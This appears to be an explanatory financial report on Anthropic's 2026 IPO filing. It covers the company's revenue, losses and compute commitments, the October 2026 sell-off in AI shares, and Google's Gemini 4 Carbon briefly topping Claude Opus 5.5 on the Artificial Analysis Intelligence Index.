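# Market conditions and investor doubts after Anthropic's S-1 filing, October to December 2026

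## What Anthropic filed in October 2026 and what investors expected it to be worth

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Shares of AI companies were falling at the time, and lenders and investors had grown wary of how much the industry was spending. Within two weeks some large investors were disputing a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a few suggested that Anthropic delay the IPO. Anthropic still priced its shares above its announced range on 18 November.

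### How a large IPO works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks. The company may first submit a confidential draft, so that the SEC can ask for changes before rivals and the press see any numbers. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June. It said that day that this gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review, and that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct the company's finances from public records, warned that the filing might stay sealed for months, and it stayed sealed for almost five.

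Anthropic's public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has blanks on its cover for the share count and price range, and includes a notice that nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect. Existing holders are offering some of the shares, and Anthropic will get no money from those sales.

The company may begin its roadshow fifteen days after the public filing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). At a roadshow, executives and bankers pitch the offering to fund managers in a series of presentations. Companies may also sound out big institutions earlier, and Anthropic held an investor day in San Francisco on 14 October, twelve days before the public could read the prospectus.

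Around the start of the roadshow, the company amends its S-1 to add a price range. Investors then tell the underwriters, the banks that run the sale, how many shares they would buy and at what price, and the banks record these orders in a "book". The company can raise the range if orders come in quickly, or lower it or postpone the sale if there are too few. The company and its banks then agree on a single price, the SEC declares the registration effective, and the investors in the book get their shares at that price. Trading normally opens the next day. Ordinary buy and sell orders on the exchange set the price of the first trade, so it can be very different from the IPO price.

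The underwriters usually hold an option to buy extra shares at the IPO price, less their fee, if they sell more than the planned amount. News reports of the same IPO therefore often give two totals for the money raised.

### Valuation and annualized revenue

Suppose a software company has 100 million shares and sells stock at $20. Its basic valuation is $2 billion. Employees hold options and stock awards that could become another 12 million shares, and a lender holds a note that converts into 8 million more. The fully diluted valuation includes those shares, so it is 120 million times $20, or $2.4 billion. Both valuations are correct, and news reports often don't say which they are using. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) put the top of Anthropic's November offer at $1.02 trillion, but readers needed to know which shares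 that figure counted before comparing it with other valuations.

Suppose the same company took in $10 million in September. Its annualized revenue, or run rate, is twelve times that, $120 million. Over the past twelve months it may have taken in only $70 million, because sales were lower in the spring. The faster a company grows, the wider this gap gets, and Anthropic's was very wide. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

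*Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that the run rate had been $4 billion a year earlier. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion by the time of the May funding round. Futurum also cautions against comparing these figures directly with the revenue of listed software companies, partly because Anthropic's sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can be counted either gross, at the full price the customer pays, or net of the partner's share.

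### What Anthropic sells, and its first half of 2026

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which pay according to how much they use Claude for coding, accounting and other office work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts these usage fees at about $13.1 billion in the first half, roughly 80% of revenue. Individual subscriptions made up much less. The fastest-growing product has been Claude Code, a programming tool launched in mid-2025 that reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months. According to Tully's count from the S-1, 11,900 businesses now each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025.

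Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, fourteen times the $1.163 billion it made in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half. It reported an adjusted operating income of $1.618 billion, a margin of 10%, after adding back about $2.3 billion of costs, including the shares it gives to employees. Its first adjusted operating profit came in the second quarter, as the Financial Times had reported before the filing. Technology companies commonly make this adjustment, but pay in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

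Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its profits. Operations brought in $3.93 billion in the half, and the company spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. Tully wrote that he was surprised by how low that spending was. It was low because Anthropic has mostly rented its computing power from companies that own the data centers. Tully notes that Anthropic now plans in some cases to buy the chips itself, which would use far more cash up front.

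Computing is the largest expense. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Reports disagree on the total spent. EconoTimes gives $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure in the half-year, which fits the ratios in the S-1. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, as does Garfinkle (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. Research computing cannot exceed total computing, so the $9.7 billion is probably the entire research budget, including salaries. Garfinkle was more struck by the $3 billion or more that Anthropic spent on marketing.

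### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Headlines focused on Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out on the morning of the filing that this was one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded. Of the $80.7 billion, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

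A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Until it converts, the company records it as debt, and a company that carries the note at fair value must update that value every reporting period. When the company's valuation rises, the shares the note can convert into are worth more, so the recorded debt grows and the company reports the increase as a loss. For example, suppose a $100 million note converts into 1% of a company worth $10 billion. If the company's value rises to $30 billion, the note is worth $300 million, and the company reports a $200 million loss without paying out any cash.

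In its filing, Anthropic also attributes the charge mainly to the increase in its valuation. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, that the notes had in effect already converted. When a note converts, the holder gets shares in place of the debt. The cost falls on the older shareholders, who own a smaller share of a company that has become more valuable, and Anthropic pays no cash.

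The $72.4 billion charge and the operating loss account for all but about $7.7 billion of the net loss, and the rest comes from other items below the operating line. The net loss is still a poor guide to the business, and this seems true of earlier periods too. Anthropic lost $13 billion in the first half of 2025, when its total computing bill was $2.3 billion. Ordinary spending could hardly have produced a loss that large, so similar charges very likely account for most of it.

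### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Readers of the S-1 calculated very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments (its contracts to buy or rent chips, data-center capacity and cloud services in future years) because they counted different things. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Garfinkle gives up to $567 billion, of which as much as $120.5 billion goes to SpaceX through 2029. Tully adds up seven contracts and gets $630 billion. Mowshowitz, who read the text most closely, gets roughly $800 billion and expects Anthropic to need more.

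For a shareholder, the most useful number may be the $441 billion that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. This is the 70% of Tully's $630 billion total that he reports Anthropic cannot cancel. By Tully's count, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, a little over a quarter of the $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts the money on hand at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised since the company began. Tully thought the IPO would add another $100 billion.

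The rest has to come from customers, and most of them have committed to little. Many contracts let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has offered businesses lower rates to move them onto multi-year deals with a minimum spend, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. If competition forces it to cut prices, its revenue will fall while its computing bills stay the same. Anthropic lists this risk in the prospectus, where it also writes, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". The commitments look bearable at two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing, but they would become harder to meet if growth slowed before the larger bills came due.

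Buyers of the new shares will have little control over Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

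The prospectus also warns that advanced AI may pose catastrophic or existential risks, a warning rare in a stock offering. In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, Ro (2026) argued that this alone was no reason to sell, because anyone who survived such a catastrophe would have bigger worries than money.

### SpaceX as the precedent

Investors had one recent offering of this size to compare with Anthropic's. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, had listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June and raised a record $75 billion. Including the extra shares for the underwriters, the total was $86.2 billion according to Bloomberg and $85.7 billion according to the New York Times. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic expected its offering to be at least as large.

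Accounts of how SpaceX shares then performed can seem contradictory, mostly because they measure from different starting prices. IPO buyers paid $135 a share, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion. CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* reported that the first trade was at $150. The shares gained 19% on the first day, according to Ro, which implies a close near $161. Four days after the debut, ABC News' *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why* (2026) ranked SpaceX as the world's fifth-largest company by market value. On the afternoon of 26 October, the day Anthropic filed, the shares traded at about $148.

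An investor who got shares in the IPO was up almost 10% after four months. One who bought at the first trade was about even, and one who bought at the first day's close had lost around 8%. Ro also puts SpaceX's value that afternoon at more than $2 trillion. Scaling the $1.77 trillion by the change in price gives only about $1.94 trillion. The two figures most likely differ because they use different share counts.

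For Anthropic this was mildly good news. The market had absorbed a $75 billion share sale, and the commentators who called the SpaceX price ridiculous in June had not yet been proved right. Ro compares this with a longer record from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In Ritter's data, the average IPO also rises by about 19% on its first day, but a buyer who then holds it for three years does about 21% worse than the market.

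### From $965 billion to $2 trillion, and partway back

Anthropic had last sold shares in May, when investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which Fiegerman notes includes the new money. The New York Times reported $900 billion for the same round, which excludes the $65 billion. The Times also used a lower figure than Bloomberg for OpenAI, $730 billion rather than $852 billion, presumably for the same reason.

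By August the valuation under discussion had doubled to about $2 trillion. The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the conversations, reported that Anthropic's bankers were suggesting that figure to potential investors. Six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected at least that much, and one thought $3 trillion was defensible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO*, which summarizes the Financial Times report, stresses that the company's executives had set no target, even in private. The backers had based their own models on annualized revenue reaching $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year.

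These people either owned the shares or stood to earn fees from selling them, which is a reason to discount what they said. The same August reports also noted that Anthropic's leading model cost more than two and a half times as much to use as OpenAI's flagship, and that some companies were capping their AI budgets or moving to cheaper models.

Doubts about a $2 trillion valuation appeared in print before Anthropic shared its third-quarter numbers. On 1 October, a headline on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn described a feverish Silicon Valley asking for $2 trillion and a cool Wall Street that would accept only $1.5 trillion. At its investor day on 14 October, Anthropic disclosed that its revenue was still rising fast but more slowly than in the spring. *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, Weinberg's exclusive in The Information, reported that some attendees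 concluded the company would have to restrain its target.

In *Anthropic估值预期承压*, a Wallstreetcn summary of that report, 杨 writes that some prospective investors were discussing a valuation below $1.5 trillion, whereas certain banks had privately talked of about $2 trillion. 杨 also notes that Anthropic had not formally lowered any figure. Reuters reported much the same on 15 October in *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* (Vinn and Sen, 2026), which cited four people familiar with the matter and linked the new caution to wider worries about the cost of financing AI.

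According to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the investor briefing. The article, published on a small website in early November, relied on another site's summary of Bloomberg's report, so the exact range is somewhat uncertain. The decline itself is well supported, since Reuters and The Information also found it through their own sources.

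On the day of the filing, press figures for Anthropic's expected valuation still differed by half a trillion dollars. Reuters reported $1.5 trillion and, according to *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026), explained it as a drop from $2 trillion after the investor event. The New York Times reported $2 trillion. Nolan gave a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and a day later Tully gave $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Tully added that this would make Anthropic's market debut the second largest ever, behind SpaceX's. That ranking is correct only if it uses SpaceX's value after its first day of trading, because SpaceX was worth less than $1.8 trillion at its IPO price.

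The Reuters figure was probably the best guide to what buyers were thinking, because it was the only one reported with an explanation of what had changed since the summer. Even so, $1.5 trillion was 55% above the valuation investors had paid in May, and Anthropic had not yet listed a price on the cover of its filing.

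## The fall in AI shares in October 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, the index of nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October, eight days before Anthropic's investor day. By 30 October, four days after Anthropic published its prospectus, the index had fallen 7.8% to 25,437. The Nasdaq 100, which holds the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, lost 9.1% over the same 18 trading days. Many AI shares fell much further. The timing was bad for Anthropic because fund managers were likely to use the prices of those shares to value the company.

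### From a record to the edge of a correction

There was little sign of trouble on 6 October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was worth close to $6 trillion. Lisa Su, who runs its rival AMD, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the bank UBS, remained confident in AI but warned that the gains were coming from fewer companies.

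Chip shares began to slip the next day. Most of the damage to the wider index came on four days.

| Date | Composite close | Change on the day | Below the record | Main causes that reporters named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | 26,692.87 | −1.9% | 3.3% | Faster inflation, fear of higher interest rates |
| 16 October | 26,140.03 | −2.1% | 5.3% | Debts of data-center companies, oil prices |
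| 22 October | 26,008.86 | −2.6% | 5.8% | AI spending, Meta's outlook |
| 30 October | 25,437.00 | −2.9% | 7.8% | Results from Amazon, Alphabet and Intel |

The Composite lost more than 500 points on each of these four days, 2,526 points in all. It gained a net 363 points over the other 14 days, so its loss for the whole period was 2,163 points. Twice it recovered about 2% within a few days and then fell again. It fell more than 500 points for a fifth time on 5 November, after the midterm elections.

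On 30 October the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.46% to 28,384.85. At its lowest that day it was 10.0% below its record of 31,224.47 (Ehsan, 2026, *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction*). By the usual convention, a 10% fall counts as a correction only when measured at the close, and buyers returned before then. October was the index's worst month since March 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美国股市：纳斯达克100指数重挫3.5% AI投资疑虑加剧科技股抛售* (2026).

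### Doubt that the spending will earn a return

A company that builds a data center pays for the buildings and chips at the start and earns the money back over several years. If it spends $10 billion on equipment that lasts five years, for example, it must earn $2 billion a year after running costs just to recover what it spent. Investors who expect it to earn $3 billion a year expect a total profit of $5 billion. If they lower their estimate to $2 billion a year, they expect no profit at all. A moderate drop in expected income can therefore cause a large drop in the share price, and if the company borrowed the $10 billion, its lenders start to worry too.

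Investors feared that companies like CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build the data-center capacity it rents out, would not make a profit in time to repay their debts. CoreWeave's shares lost about 25% in the five trading days to 16 October, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026), a Reuters report. The same report says the market was also worried that day by news that some investors wanted a lower valuation for Anthropic. So the sell-off and the doubts about Anthropic's price were reinforcing each other.

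On 12 October Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, warned that a lack of capital could become a bigger obstacle to building AI data centers than any shortage of chips, memory or electricity. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026) reported that he likened many AI investors to gamblers in a casino. Broadcom sells chips to the companies building these data centers, so Tan had good reason to play the problem down. A week later, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares rebound* (2026) quoted Ron Albahary, chief investment officer at the wealth manager LNW, as saying that before the sell-off "investors were assuming that all AI investments were going to pay off".

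Customers clearly want computing power, however. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the third quarter, and Intel's managers told investors that demand for data-center products exceeded supply. It is less clear whether customers can pay enough, for long enough, to cover the cost of building the data centers. Some of the largest customers are AI developers that themselves rely on investors' money. Anthropic's cash covers a little over a quarter of what it owes under contracts it cannot cancel, so the return on many data centers depends on whether Anthropic's customers keep spending.

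### Spending plans and disappointing forecasts

Share prices reflect what analysts expect a company to earn. When results or forecasts are lower than that, investors also lower their estimates for later years, and the price can fall even though the business is growing.

The clearest case is Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shares fell more than 12% on 29 October. Its third-quarter revenue rose 25% to $127.58 billion but missed expectations, and its net income fell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) also gives Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after investment in equipment and buildings, as minus $9.07 billion. A company with negative free cash flow has to use savings or borrow to keep building.

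Amazon reported earnings that evening. It still expected about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, while growth in its online sales had slowed to a three-year low, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*. Alphabet's advertising revenue had grown at its slowest pace in five quarters. Investors will tolerate heavy spending while the older business pays for it, but growth in both companies' older businesses was slowing. 中财网 raises the possibility that AI itself is weakening those businesses.

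Meta's shares fell about 7% on 22 October, even though its revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%, beat expectations. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) gives Meta's spending outlook as a reason other companies' shares fell too, because it made investors worry about how the industry would finance itself. SpaceX fell over 9% that day, more than erasing the previous day's rally, which had followed its first profitable quarter. This mattered for Anthropic because SpaceX was the only recent IPO of comparable size.

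The 28.6% fall in Intel's shares on 30 October is weaker evidence about AI demand than the headlines suggested. Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the $17.3 billion analysts had expected. It blamed much of the weakness on high memory prices, which were hurting sales of personal computers. 中财网 adds that supply problems were holding back Intel's data-center products. Neither problem means that customers wanted less AI computing.

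### Higher interest rates

Interest rates affect share prices by changing what investors will pay today for future profits and what it costs to borrow.

Suppose a company will make a profit of $1 billion ten years from now, and investors want a return of 8% a year. They will pay about $463 million for that profit today, which is $1 billion divided by 1.08 ten times. If interest rates rise and investors want 9%, they will pay only $422 million, or 8.8% less. The same change lowers the value of a profit due a year from now by only 0.9%. Rising rates therefore most reduce the value of companies, such as Anthropic, whose large profits are far in the future.

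Interest rates were high. On 6 October the yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.28%, and long-term yields were close to levels last seen in 2002. On 14 October a report showed that inflation had sped up in September, and investors began to expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026) linked the day's losses to that report and noted that higher borrowing costs could slow the building of data centers. Barclays expected quarter-point increases in December and January.

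Present values don't explain the rest of the month very well, though. The Nasdaq set its record while the ten-year yield was near its peak, and by 30 October the yield had fallen to 4.93%. On 22 October the yield had its largest one-day drop of the year and the Composite lost 2.6%, as nervous investors sold technology shares and bought government bonds. By the arithmetic above, a fall of 0.35 percentage points in the required return would have made that distant profit worth about 3% more. If investors were discounting AI profits more heavily at the end of October, they were doing so because they thought those profits were riskier.

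The cost of borrowing is the more convincing link. A data center that earns 10% a year on its cost is a good investment for a company that borrows at 6%, but it loses money for one that borrows at 15%, the yield at which CoreWeave's bonds were trading. High government yields raise interest costs for every borrower, but the extra interest that lenders demand from a weak company can rise even when government yields are falling.

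### Why chipmakers fell first

When Amazon or Meta spends money on a data center, much of it becomes revenue for chipmakers. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 AI chips and buys 50,000 more this year, then only 25,000 next year. Its total still grows by a sixth next year, from 150,000 to 175,000, and it can keep renting out all of them. Its cash flow improves because it is spending less, but the chipmaker's sales to that customer fall by half.

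A chipmaker's profits can fall faster than its sales because its design and factory costs don't shrink with its orders. The midpoint of Intel's revenue forecast was about 10% below what analysts had expected, but its earnings forecast of 25 cents per share was 44% below.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell on each of the first four trading days after the Nasdaq's record. It lost 7.2% on 30 October and 15.4% over the month. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips, each lost less than 2% on 30 October. Amazon had not reduced its spending plan, so investors were selling chip shares because they thought cuts might come. Apple, which spends far less on data centers, overtook Nvidia as the most valuable company.

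Nvidia fell 4.2% on 30 October to $204.64 a share. Ehsan puts its market value that day at $4.94 trillion, which implies about $5.16 trillion on 29 October. The shares closed at $186.64 on 6 November, according to Rahman (2026) in Newsweek. If the number of shares was unchanged, Nvidia was then worth about $4.5 trillion and had lost roughly $650 billion in six trading days, much of it on 5 November. *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent, no longer second biggest company* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports a further loss of over $400 billion by 10 November. That brings the total since 29 October to more than $1 trillion. Rahman and CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* (2026) both link the later losses to news about Nvidia's chief executive, which Rahman traces to a New York Times report.

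Those later losses are therefore a poor measure of opinion about AI spending, whereas the first $650 billion was lost before Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into the matter. Some reports give a larger total because they measure from an earlier date. IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026) measures its $1.57 trillion from the 52-week high.

### The case for an ordinary retreat

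Some analysts and portfolio managers were not surprised that chip and data-center shares fell after such large gains, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Nasdaq Composite was up almost 19% for the year at its October record and still up about 9% on 30 October. The Nasdaq 100 had risen 35% between 27 March and 6 October. It had also fallen more than 10% from a record twice earlier in 2026, in the spring and the summer, and both times it then set new records.

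The selling was also narrow. On 22 October most American shares rose, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), although the Nasdaq had one of its worst days of the month. Over October, every sector of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained except technology and communication services. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 big companies, ended the month slightly above its 6 October level. This looks more like investors moving money from one part of the market to another than a panic.

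Ehsan says the worry had changed since the earlier falls, and investors were now asking whether hundreds of billions of dollars of data-center spending would pay off. Matt Maley, a strategist at Miller Tabak, warned in 中财网 that if the main indexes started to fall, investors might move into cash instead of other shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end lower amid chip selloff* (2026) reported that the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones compared conditions to those just before the dot-com crash and said he would bet against American shares throughout 2027.

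For most of the big technology companies, the October share prices are consistent with either reading. CoreWeave's fall is harder to explain as an ordinary retreat, because its bonds fell along with its shares. People sell shares after a steep rise to lock in their gains, but bonds pay no more than the promised interest and repayment. A yield above 15% means that lenders saw a serious risk of not being paid. Investors had also become more cautious about unlisted companies. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that by 30 October some investors had reduced their commitments to OpenAI's new funding round.

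## Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place from Claude Opus 5.5

On 28 October, two days after Anthropic published its prospectus, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Claude Opus 5.5 in the Intelligence Index. The testing company Artificial Analysis computes this ranking of AI models from nine tests. Carbon scored 59, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus 5.5 had scored 58 the day before, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so a rival model that is about as good and costs less could take business from Anthropic or force it to cut prices.

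### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched version 5 of the index on 27 October, so Opus 5.5 led the new version for a single day. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the index.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Leader after Carbon's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for business projects that run over several weeks | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
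| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete office jobs across apps such as Gmail and Salesforce | 5% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
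| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing | 15% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% | Gemini 4 Carbon |

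Carbon placed first on four benchmarks, which together carry 45% of the total weight. It took the lead from Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and from GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. AI models grade some of the work. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to limit bias toward one company's models.

Carbon leads largely because it guesses less. AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions, contributes two numbers to the index. The share of right answers makes up 10% of the index, and how rarely the model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer makes up 5%. Carbon's rate of wrong guesses was 11%, and Opus 5.5's was 50%. At a weight of 5%, that 39-percentage-point difference comes to almost two index points, or twice Carbon's overall lead.

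Opus 5.5 probably answered more questions correctly than Carbon, which got 58% right. If the test's combined score is right answers minus wrong ones, the scores of 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5 imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65% right. A law firm may well prefer Carbon because it guesses less, but a different weighting of the same results could have kept Opus 5.5 in first place.

### How much a one-point lead means

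Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so solving five more would raise a model's index score by about one point.

The choice of tests matters even more. Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the previous version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Within a month, Argon trailed Astra by 50 to 57 on version 5, mostly because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about building meaningful tests of the best models.

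The published scores also come from the models' most expensive settings. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its "max" effort setting, which lets it reason longest. At low effort it scored 35, for about a tenth of the cost. Many businesses choose cheaper settings for routine work, and they can't tell from the top scores which model is better at those settings.

Most customers could not switch to Carbon until 10 November, when Google made it generally available. Before then, Google gave access only to selected users, including cybersecurity teams.

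Opus 5.5 kept its lead in coding. On Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with a programming tool, Opus 5.5 scored 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code and Carbon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity. Artificial Analysis pointed out that Google had long been weak in this area. Because coding matters most to Anthropic's sales, a lead of only three points was probably worse news for the company than second place in the main ranking.

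### Carbon's price and Anthropic's margins

AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Carbon's standard price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Google halved both until 30 November. ClawBeat's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026), a summary of a newsletter, reports that the discounted price is half the price of Opus 5.5. If that is right, the two models have the same standard price.

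Cost per finished task is a better comparison, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. At standard prices, Carbon cost $7.76 per task on the Intelligence Index, 23% less than Opus 5.5 at $10.04, partly because it produced 123,000 output tokens per task against 173,000 for Opus 5.5. With Google's discount, Carbon's cost would fall to about $3.88. The cost difference was wider on the research firm SemiAnalysis's own test of professional work, where Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher but cost $51 per task against $16 for Carbon, according to TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026).

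These costs exclude the time people spend checking the work. In *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, Franzen (2026) notes that a model with cheaper tokens can cost more once a buyer counts retries and human corrections. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, 83 seconds of extra checking cancel out the $2.28 that Carbon saves per task at standard prices.

Still, a cheaper rival can hurt Anthropic even if no customer leaves. A large customer can use Google's price to bargain, or keep Claude for difficult work and send the rest elsewhere. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which came out around the same time as Carbon, already divides programming work between Anthropic and OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis found Copilot Fusion scored two points below Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, at half the cost.

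Price cuts would sharply reduce Anthropic's margins. In the second quarter, the company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, which left $1.08 for everything else. If it cut prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, it would earn $1.66 and have 66 cents left, a drop of 39%. Usage would have to rise by more than 60% to make up the difference, assuming computing costs rose at the same rate.

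Google may be able to keep prices low for longer than Anthropic. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) points out that Google owns its chips, its cloud service and many of the products through which people use its models. But low prices cost Google money too, and Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative in the third quarter.

A good objection to this is that Anthropic's revenue grew very fast even though it had cheaper, nearly equal rivals long before Carbon. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found competing models within one to three points of Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of its cost per task. The day before Carbon's result, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of Opus 5.5's cost.

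Businesses have evidently been willing to pay more for Claude than its index scores alone would justify. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, almost twice OpenAI's share. The estimate misses much of Google's business, because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud contracts. Carbon added to the competitive pressure that Anthropic had so far withstood, and Google was now also close to Anthropic in coding.

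### The ranking in November

Carbon was first for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it had taken the lead by the time Google put Carbon on general sale the next day, so most customers could not buy Carbon while it ranked first.

| Model | Company | First result on version 5 | Score in mid-November | Standard price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
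| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | By 10 November | 65 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 61 | $3 / $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 28 October | 60 | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 27 October | 59 | $4 / $20 (implied) |

Anthropic regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2, a very expensive model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that it cost $26.54 per task, the highest of 73 comparable models, and took 44 minutes per task, against a median of 13. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judged that it was worth using only at high effort and was still very expensive despite a price cut.

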